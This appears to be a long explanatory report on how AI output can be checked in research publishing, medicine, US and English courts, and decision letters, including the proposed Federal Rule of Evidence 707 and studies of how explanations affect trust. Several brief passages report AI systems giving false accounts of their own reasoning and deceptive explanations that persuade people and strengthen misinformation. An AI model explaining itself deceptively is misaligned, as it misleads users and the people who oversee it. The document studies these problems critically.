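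### Making authors answer for their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has instead focused on whether authors understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives three reasons for changing the rules for 2027. AI has made it easy to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, so the committee feared too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, while submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

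The main rules and the reasons for them are:

| Rule for 2027 | Reason |
|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | The committee needs time to discuss each paper properly |
| Authors give their names, and all must be human | People should stand behind their work, and editors can find reviewers without conflicts of interest |
| STOC publishes every submission | Authors will be less tempted to submit unfinished drafts, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
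| An author explains the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes | The committee wants evidence that the authors understand it |

Authors may use AI to write their papers if they disclose any substantial use, and STOC lets reviewers use it with the authors' consent. Reviewers don't have to watch the authors' video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A correct and important theorem could be rejected because nobody could explain it. That is defensible for a conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another, but it would be a bad rule for an archive of proved theorems.

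Despite the limit of five, the public list from STOC contains 1,665 papers, twice the usual total and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had predicted. The video is also an imperfect test, because an author could rehearse a script that a language model wrote. Answers to ten minutes of live questions would be much harder to fake, but arranging this for 1,665 papers would take a great deal of reviewers' time.

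### Results outside mathematics

Some discoveries outside pure mathematics are also hard to make and easy to check. Several widely used American cryptography standards depend on elliptic curves generated from numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a backdoor. According to an NSA employee's recollection, the seeds came from a joke phrase. People searched for the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding it. Suppose an AI system reported that the seeds came instead from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock.

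A reviewer can check such a claim by running the generator from the proposed starting value and comparing the output with the published seed. If the clock could have supplied any of 2³² starting values (about four billion), the chance that one of them would produce a given 160-bit seed by accident is about 2³² ÷ 2¹⁶⁰, or 2⁻¹²⁸, which is negligible. The reviewer would not have to trust the AI system or understand how it searched. A match would make a backdoor much less plausible, but it could not by itself prove that the NSA used the first seeds it generated.

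Most empirical claims about AI have no such check. Suppose a developer reports that its software detects a cancer with 95% accuracy on 2,000 scans. If some patients' scans were in both the training data and the test data, the software may have learned to recognise those patients, and its accuracy on new patients could be far lower. A reviewer would see nothing wrong in the manuscript. With the code and a list of anonymous patient numbers, she could find the overlap in minutes. Rerunning the code would not reveal it, because the same mistake would produce the same 95%.

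Releasing data and code therefore helps most when somebody examines them, and even then it can't show how the software will perform elsewhere. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at a Michigan hospital system. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The developer had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. They didn't need the developer's code because their hospital already used the program. Reviewers can test software this way when trade secrets or medical privacy prevent the release of code or data.

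#### Reporting standards for medical AI

Medical journals have adopted checklists so that readers at least know what researchers tested. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for clinical trials, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, how they selected its input and dealt with poor-quality data, and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also report any analysis of its errors. TRIPOD+AI, from 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models.

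Each of these details gives a critic something to challenge. If a hospital buys version 4 of a program, its doctors can object that the trial tested version 2. But CONSORT-AI doesn't require authors to give others access to the system or its code, only to state whether access is available. Reviewers may also fail to enforce a checklist. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* suggests making reviewers' task easier by having authors complete a questionnaire that shows where each important detail appears in the manuscript.

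#### Papers and reviews written by AI

AI now writes some papers and some peer reviews. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three entirely AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' knowledge, and one received scores high enough for acceptance. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and three papers is a tiny sample, but the result shows that a fluent machine-written paper can satisfy reviewers.

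Later that year, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is uncertain. If it is roughly right, many authors received a machine's opinion from a reviewer they believed had read their work. Peer review then loses some of its value as independent evidence, particularly if the same few models write both the papers and the reviews, since they may miss the same errors.

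Still, human reviewers set a low standard, and the problems that readers found in Masullo's draft suggest that AI can be a very useful critic. An editor can check a specific objection, such as a wrong step on a particular page, whether a person or a machine raised it. A machine's general verdict that a paper is "sound" is worth much less if nobody has measured the machine's error rate. Researchers could measure that rate by planting errors in papers, as Schroter and colleagues did to test human reviewers.

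### What courts and the public can borrow

Buzzard's question, whether a formal statement matches the intended one, is useful well beyond mathematics, and asking it seldom takes much expertise. When a bank says its credit model is 92% accurate, an applicant or a judge can ask what the model predicts, for which borrowers and over what period. A DNA laboratory should likewise be able to say exactly which kinds of mixture its validation study covered.

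Courts can also borrow the practice of letting outsiders repeat a check. Rubinstein's published scripts let mathematicians do this, roughly as access to TrueAllele's source code was meant to let Corey Pickett's expert do. Members of the public mostly can't run the scripts, but they can see that several people with no stake in the result got the same answer. STOC insists on a human author who can explain the work, and courts go further by letting an opponent cross-examine the expert.

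Peer review itself transfers less well. American judges may consider it when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, but reviewers assess a method in general and never see the defendant's sample or the applicant's file. Scientists can also leave a question open until somebody repeats the study, but a court has to decide the case, and a family that has lost its housing allowance can't wait that long.

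Agencies and lenders could easily adopt the planted-error experiment. A welfare agency might add 60 invented appeals to its officers' normal work each year, each with a known mistake such as another person's debts or a missing letter. If the officers caught only 20, about the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found major errors, claimants would have good reason to think that a failed appeal is weak evidence that the original decision was right.

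## Proving reliability under the rules of evidence

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a machine's output (its admissibility), and if it is admitted, the jurors decide how far to believe it (its weight). A defendant who thinks a DNA program misread his sample can therefore challenge the result twice. The first challenge usually matters more, because jurors who have heard that a match is a billion to one will find it hard to forget.

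### Daubert and Rule 702

American courts used to admit scientific evidence if specialists generally accepted the method, a test that comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). Some states, including New York and Washington, still apply it. The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Federal judges now have to decide whether a method is reliable, and the Court suggested five things to consider:

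- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- how often it errs;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether specialists generally accept it.

None of these factors is required. For software, the error rate is probably the most informative factor and peer review the least informative, since reviewers miss most errors even in ordinary papers.

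Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. In the Minnesota case where the court excluded a five-person DNA mixture, the problem was with the fourth requirement, because the laboratory had gone beyond what its validation covered.

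Since 2023, the rule has stated that the judge must find all this more likely than not. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules.

Rule 702 works fairly well when an expert relies on software. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) cites *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, in which a federal court in Delaware excluded the testimony of a damages expert who had used two commercial tools to assess eight patents. The expert could not explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood the other, but had given its factors equal weight without any reason to think they reflected a patent's value.

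### When nobody can answer for the machine

Suppose a ceiling camera captures a blurred picture of a shop robber. A police officer runs it through facial recognition software, which returns the defendant's photograph, and she testifies at trial that the system identified him. She can operate the software but does not know how it compares faces. Because she offers no expert opinion of her own, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

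The prosecutor might need to satisfy only Rule 901, which concerns authenticity. For machine output, this requires evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", and the judge need only think that a reasonable jury could find that it does. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that the software is reliable could therefore admit the match under Rule 901, but would have to exclude it under Rule 702.

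The Committee's example of this low standard is *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a case about stolen mail. A woman posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own home and followed it to the defendant's address. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested it once by posting it to her brother. A federal appeals court held that this was enough to meet the standard. Other judges have demanded more under the same rule. In *United States v. Gogic*, prosecutors offered spreadsheets from European police containing decrypted messages, supported only by a generic certificate. The court refused to admit them without better evidence of their accuracy.

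The rule against hearsay doesn't fill the gap either. It generally stops a witness from repeating what someone else said outside court, so that the other side can question the person who said it. But it covers only statements by people, and a program cannot testify. A defence lawyer could ask a human face examiner whether she knew about the defendant's criminal record, or why she rejected another candidate. The officer in the example could not answer either question about the software.

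A chatbot would answer such questions, but the experiments with planted reasons suggest that its answer might well be false. Rerunning the software with a different picture would reveal far more, and the defence can do that only if it has access to the software.

### Proposed Rule 707

In 2025, the Committee proposed a new rule to close the gap, and Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025) recommended publishing it for comment. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reported at the time that Committee members did not necessarily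 support the text they were sending out.

The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026). Furman counted 59 by the February 2026 deadline, of which three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it could include faxes and emails.

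The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule, despite its laudable aims, would let in more unreliable testimony. Other critics similarly feared that setting conditions for admitting machine evidence without an expert would give parties a new way to avoid calling one. Another critic, Lawyers for Civil Justice, wanted the rule to make expert testimony the expected route and to list factors such as training data and error rates in its text. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, reasoning in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should therefore meet the same standards.

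#### The May 2026 redraft

On 7 May 2026, the Committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another required an expert at trial as well. Members preferred the third, under which a party must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

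This version would also require reasonable notice to the other side, to give it a fair chance to respond. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It would not apply to facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

The definition of AI still needs work. The draft takes its definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. Read literally, this might include a thermostat, but it is much less clear whether it would include the AirTag. The new rule might therefore not change the result in the Committee's own example.

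The preferred version may also let parties avoid calling an expert at trial. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the Committee, reads "provide" as not always requiring the expert to testify, and notes that parties already submit experts' conclusions to judges in writing. A prosecutor could then satisfy the judge with an affidavit and present the match to the jury with nobody for the defense to cross-examine. The draft's explanatory note suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. An earlier draft said "reliable — or unreliable". Because a warning is a weak replacement for a witness, requiring the expert at trial seems better for prosecution evidence, where the defendant's liberty is at stake and the government chose to use the software. The cost of bringing an expert to trial would be harder to justify in a small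 civil claim.

#### The October session and what followed

The Committee planned to discuss the redraft with technologists and lawyers in Boston on 15 October rather than publish it. The session would also cover a separate draft rule on deepfakes. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged participants to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

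A rule now looks unlikely. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid worries about burdens on lawyers, the slowness of rulemaking and the definition of AI. The Standing Committee, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

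### The draft note's checklist

The note attached to the redraft may be more useful than the rule itself, because it lists considerations that judges could already apply under Rule 702. The table shows how they apply to the robbery example.

| What the judge considers | Question about the face match |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs, including the training data, represent the relevant population | Did the developer train the software on enough people of the defendant's age, sex and ethnicity? |
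| Whether tests took place in sufficiently similar conditions | Did anyone test it on blurred pictures taken from above? |
| What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output | Can the police run the same picture through the same version and get the same list of candidates? |
| Whether independent organisations have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have access | Has anyone but the developer measured its errors, and may the defence's expert use it? |
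| Whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works | Does the defence know the threshold for a match and which other faces scored highly? |

The last item bases the standard of disclosure on that for a human expert, who would have to reveal the basis of an opinion. Trade secrets complicate such disclosure in American courts, as they do under EU law.

An AI system can satisfy most of the list even if its own developers cannot explain how it works. The note advises judges that an inexplicable process should fail in most cases, because the party offering it has not shown that the method is reliable. But the note allows an expert to establish reliability by describing how the developer trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

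This is a sensible compromise for a factual question such as whether two pictures show the same person. Fingerprint examiners cannot fully describe how they recognise a match either, and courts can test them on prints from known sources. It would make less sense for a decision to refuse someone a benefit, because that person is entitled to the actual grounds. Even for factual questions, the defence needs to know how the defendant's picture differs from those in the tests.

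### How much an error rate proves

Suppose the developer of the face-matching software compares 300 pairs of pictures showing different people and gets no false matches. If the software wrongly matched 1% of such pairs, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting this result, because the chance of no false matches in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, which means the results are reasonably compatible with any rate up to about that level.

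Dividing three by the number of error-free trials gives a quick estimate of the bound, so showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an error. This shortcut fails for very small samples, but the full formula still works and shows that Karen's single successful test of her AirTag is, taken alone, compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The appeals court could also reasonably rely on general experience with such devices, but there would be no such experience with a new forensic program.

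The strength of the evidence also depends on which pairs were tested. If 250 of the developer's 300 pairs had shown the same person twice, only 50 could have produced a false match, and the upper bound would be nearly 6%. Three hundred pairs made from pictures of the same ten people would be weaker evidence than 300 pairs of strangers.

Suppose much larger tests establish a false match rate of one in 1,000, and the police search a database of a million people. They should expect about 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false matches. If the robber is in the database and the software finds him too, he is one of about 1,001 matches. With no other evidence, the chance that any one of them is the robber is about 0.1%. A juror who heard only the false match rate might think that chance was 99.9%.

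A match from the same software would be strong evidence if the police had already narrowed the search. Suppose the robber was one of ten people with a key to the shop, all equally likely. If the police compare one key-holder's picture and the software matches it, the chance that he is the robber is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 99%. The judge therefore needs to know how the police found the defendant as well as how often the software errs.

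Real systems usually rank the candidates, so nobody at the trial would see a list of 1,001 names. Ranking can hide the problem, because the top candidate from a million faces may simply be the person who looks most like the robber.

In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a St. Louis case, a man sued over his arrest and imprisonment, which rested largely on an erroneous facial recognition match. The database consisted largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. He alleged that the officers had no training in using the software, and a federal court let his failure-to-train claim proceed. He had already been jailed by then, so a rule that applies only at trial would have come too late to prevent it.

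### Four rulings on machine evidence

#### Loomis

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, the secret program for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges and received six years in prison. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when explaining the sentence. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how the program weighed his answers.

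The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the defendant could check the data going into the scores, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them. But it held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required future reports to include written warnings to judges that the method is secret, that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about the scores given to minority defendants.

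Those warnings imply that COMPAS would do badly on the draft note's checklist. But Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because the rules of evidence generally do not apply at sentencing. A judge who reads the warnings still doesn't know how much to discount the score.

#### Pickett

In New Jersey, by contrast, an appeal court gave Corey Pickett's expert access to TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may do with it. The developer had argued that its validation studies were sufficient and that reading the roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. It had also offered an inspection on restrictive terms. The court noted that outside reviewers had found mistakes in other DNA programs.

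The decision gives a defendant a way to look for errors that the developer's tests missed. It does not show that TrueAllele contains such errors. The federal appeals court that approved the program in 2026 was deciding a question that arises at a later stage, whether to admit its results. Code review and validation also detect different problems. A reviewer may find a faulty formula that the test samples never triggered, while tests may reveal bad results from code that looks correct.

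#### Puloka

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the defence offered a bystander's phone video that a commercial AI program had sharpened. Joshua Puloka faced murder charges over a shooting that killed three people outside a bar near Seattle, and he claimed self-defence. The enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the software had to estimate most of what jurors would see.

The trial judge applied Frye and excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the enhancement method. The man who had enhanced it had long experience of making videos but no forensic training, and he did not know what the developer had trained the program on. The jury could still see the original. The exclusion seems right, because jurors could have relied on the added detail to resolve a dispute about a hand movement without anyone knowing whether that detail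 was real. The ruling also shows that strict rules on AI evidence can restrict defendants as well as prosecutors.

#### Matter of Weber

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a family trust, an expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to check a calculation of what the trustee's decisions had cost. He could not recall his prompt, say what sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The court asked Copilot the same investment question on three computers and got about $949,000, $948,000 and a little over $951,000.

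The calculation had one correct answer, which a spreadsheet could have produced every time, but Copilot gave three different answers and nobody could tell which was closest. They differed by only about 0.3%, which might not matter much in estimating a loss. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and submit it to a Frye hearing.

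The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Copilot's reply was that experts should verify them. This was good advice, but the reply was poor evidence of reliability, since even a confident "yes" would not have proved the calculations accurate.

### Alternatives to Rule 707

The US Justice Department would prefer no new rule. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes its view that Rule 707 "would serve little purpose". The Department told the Committee that judges can already demand experts under their general power to control how parties present evidence, and that the problem has not yet appeared in court. The American Bar Association also considers the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and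 found nobody trying to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026).

Federal public defenders reply that they are already seeing such evidence. They distinguish a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about who the owner's key contacts are. Both sides may be right about what they have seen, because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas. A doubtful match can lead a defendant to plead guilty, leaving no judgment to find. The Justice Department's argument also depends on judges using their power, and the AirTag case suggests that some will accept very little proof of reliability.

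Roth broadly supports the redraft but wants a larger reform. Roth's *Machine Testimony* argues that courts have forced machine output into unsuitable categories, treating it as hearsay, physical evidence or merely a method behind an expert's opinion. When a machine conveys information, jurors need help assessing its credibility, much as they do with a human witness. Roth suggests safeguards including rules for designing and operating machines, access for the opponent before trial, ways to test a machine in court, and sometimes a requirement for corroborating evidence. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* extends the argument to other evidence whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, such as the behaviour of a sniffer dog.

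This approach would help jurors after the judge has admitted the evidence, whereas Rule 707 mostly would not. Testing the software on the defendant's own picture could be more informative than hours of questioning an expert. But the approach would need new disclosure and evidence rules, and legislators or regulators would have to impose the design standards. Reform on this scale is unlikely soon if the Committee can't agree on one page about AI.

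Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a smaller change, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. No rule now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under Bellin's proposal, a judge would exclude that testimony unless a hearsay exception applied, as if the officer had repeated a stranger's opinion.

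The proposal has the advantage that every trial lawyer already knows how hearsay works. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, but Bellin mainly needs the rule to exclude evidence by default. The proposal's weakness is that many of the hearsay exceptions rest on human behaviour. Courts trust what patients tell doctors partly because patients want the right treatment, a reason that doesn't apply to chatbots. Another exception admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and a judge applying it to software would soon have to consider validation and error rates, as under Rule 707.

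#### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's planned rules for civil cases focus on disclosure. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that a judge could require anyone offering evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and the proof that it is valid and reliable. If a party conceals that AI produced something, the court would presume it inadmissible. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee responsible, expected revised text in November 2026.

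Prompts caused particular difficulty. Lauwers points out that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with colleagues' may give a materially different result from asking about the worker's *lack* of productivity. But a prompt can reveal a lawyer's strategy, which legal privilege may protect. The draft therefore lets a party keep its prompts secret, but the judge may then exclude the output. The expert in Weber could not have disclosed his prompt because he could not remember it.

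### The English presumption about computers

The Ontario and American drafts both place the burden of proving reliability on the party that offers the machine's output. Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

Criminal courts used to be stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly. This was sometimes easy. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills could vouch for them, although she was no computer expert. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as ineffective and burdensome, and the common-law presumption then applied.

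That same year, the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. Over the next 16 years, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, often of theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on shortfalls in Horizon's figures. Many of those shortfalls did not exist. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could produce false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. An Act of Parliament in 2024 quashed most of the rest.

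The presumption let prosecutors rely on Horizon until a defendant produced evidence of a fault, but the records that might contain such evidence belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra, accused of stealing about £74,000, had her own computer expert and repeatedly asked for more data. The court refused to halt her case over the missing material, and a jury convicted her in 2010. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal later cleared her and 38 others.

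Misra's trial shows that calling an expert is not enough. The prosecution called an engineer from Fujitsu, but the jury still did not hear about important problems with the system. A full log of known errors would have helped Misra's expert more than another chance to cross-examine the engineer. The draft Rule 707 note rightly has judges consider the opponent's access and the system's records as well as the proponent's expert.

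In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether and how to change the presumption in criminal cases. It wanted to avoid making prosecutors prove the reliability of everyday material such as text messages and digital photographs, a problem of scope that had also troubled the American committee. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law.

A workable reform could keep the presumption for such material but withdraw it when software calculates or infers the fact in dispute, as Horizon did with a missing sum. Prosecutors would then have to disclose the error log and known bugs before relying on the figure. Restoring section 69 would achieve much less if someone like the store detective could again satisfy it.

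## Explaining the decision to affected people and the public

Most people who lose a loan or a benefit never see a judge. They get a letter, and whether they challenge the decision depends largely on how well they understand the letter. The housing claimant in the earlier example has to know that her three changes of address led to the refusal before she can object that they are irrelevant to her entitlement. A tenants' group that wants the agency to scrap the risk score can do without her file, but it needs to know which factors go into the score, how many eligible people the agency refuses because of it, and who they are. A letter that explains her refusal well may therefore be useless to the group.

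### Whether readers notice mistakes

Most experiments on explanations ask people to judge an AI system's answer to a question rather than a decision about themselves. They usually measure trust, which is an attitude, or reliance, which is what people do with the answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that records of conversations with AI show what users say next but rarely what they believe or later decide.

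In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary AI model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right and what accompanied it.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
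|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Some explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, a ratio of about half, not two thirds. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

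The links in that experiment led to real and relevant pages, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) also tested invalid links, in an experiment with 4,927 American adults who read AI answers about subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Links increased trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or not. Citing a regulation may therefore make a refusal letter seem more credible even if the letter misstates the regulation, so the letter should quote the relevant words.

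Readers are particularly bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% reported an error, compared with 66% when it included invented details and only 39% when it skipped an important step. Some of those reports were probably lucky guesses, since 15.5% of people who read sound reasoning also reported an error. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording.

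The housing letter had this kind of flaw because it left out the sister's note. The claimant would probably be better than Park's participants at spotting the flaw, since she knows the note exists. But she doesn't have that advantage with the risk score, because she has never heard of it.

Long explanations made people more confident in a model's answers than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, in experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The experiments involved 301 people and models that are now old. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who saw long explanations would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When people saw only a statement of how sure the model was, the figure was 57%. Matching the wording to the model's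 actual confidence improved people's judgement.

Giving people the arguments on both sides is more promising. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. However, each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers. The standard error of the 7-point improvement is about 7 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

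Palod and colleagues also found that people who saw a reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of right answers, up from 60.4% with no explanation, and 54.0% of wrong answers, almost the same as with no explanation. These figures do not support their conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. More worryingly, participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

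People's preferences are a poor guide in other studies too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to compare six layouts for a model's reasoning, some with planted errors. Participants preferred layouts that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. An agency that chose its letter by asking claimants which version they preferred might pick the one in which mistakes are hardest to find.

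### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when the reason was the uninformative "because I have to make copies". A real reason worked barely better. When the person had 20 pages, the uninformative reason had no effect, but the real one still helped. People seem to listen more carefully to reasons when the outcome matters more to them, so a refused applicant may be less likely than a laboratory volunteer to accept an empty explanation.

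Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in an app that recommends food. These produced about as much trust as real explanations, but the study had only 30 participants in three groups and could have missed a sizeable difference. In experiments with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction between people who got empty explanations and people who got useful ones, though empty explanations were not clearly more satisfying than none at all. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that useful explanations did improve people's chess, with those who received them scoring significantly better on later tests than those who received empty ones.

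*Beyond Satisfaction* also describes an earlier study in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In another study, empty explanations made human moderators of online content seem less biased, but not AI moderators. These findings are a good reason to object to the official's signature on the housing letter, because the signature may have made the software's text more credible than it would have been under the software's own name.

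AI systems that give deceptive explanations can be more convincing than honest ones and can strengthen belief in misinformation, according to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

### Whether the process seems fairer

Explanations can make a decision seem fairer as well as more believable. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people an imaginary loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people think the lender had informed them more fairly, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

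A lender could read this as advice on keeping refused customers quiet. The studies of empty explanations suggest that text that tells people nothing can earn some of the same goodwill. A better test of a notice would use real or realistic files, some with planted mistakes, and compare how many people object to mistaken refusals with how many object to correct ones. A notice that reduced both numbers equally would save the lender work without helping anyone find an error.

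### The citizens' juries

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, drew on two citizens' juries when writing guidance on explaining AI decisions. Eighteen people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, broadly representative of England, spent five days in February 2019 hearing from experts and debating whether AI systems should provide explanations even if that made the systems less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the jurors voted on three imaginary systems in four settings.

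| Setting | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors wanted job applicants to get explanations so that they could improve their chances next time. In criminal justice, they wanted explanations so that offenders could change and people could challenge bias. One group said of kidney transplants, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is the recipient's perspective, but a patient who keeps being passed over might well want to know why. Another juror worried that there would be no recourse if something went wrong.

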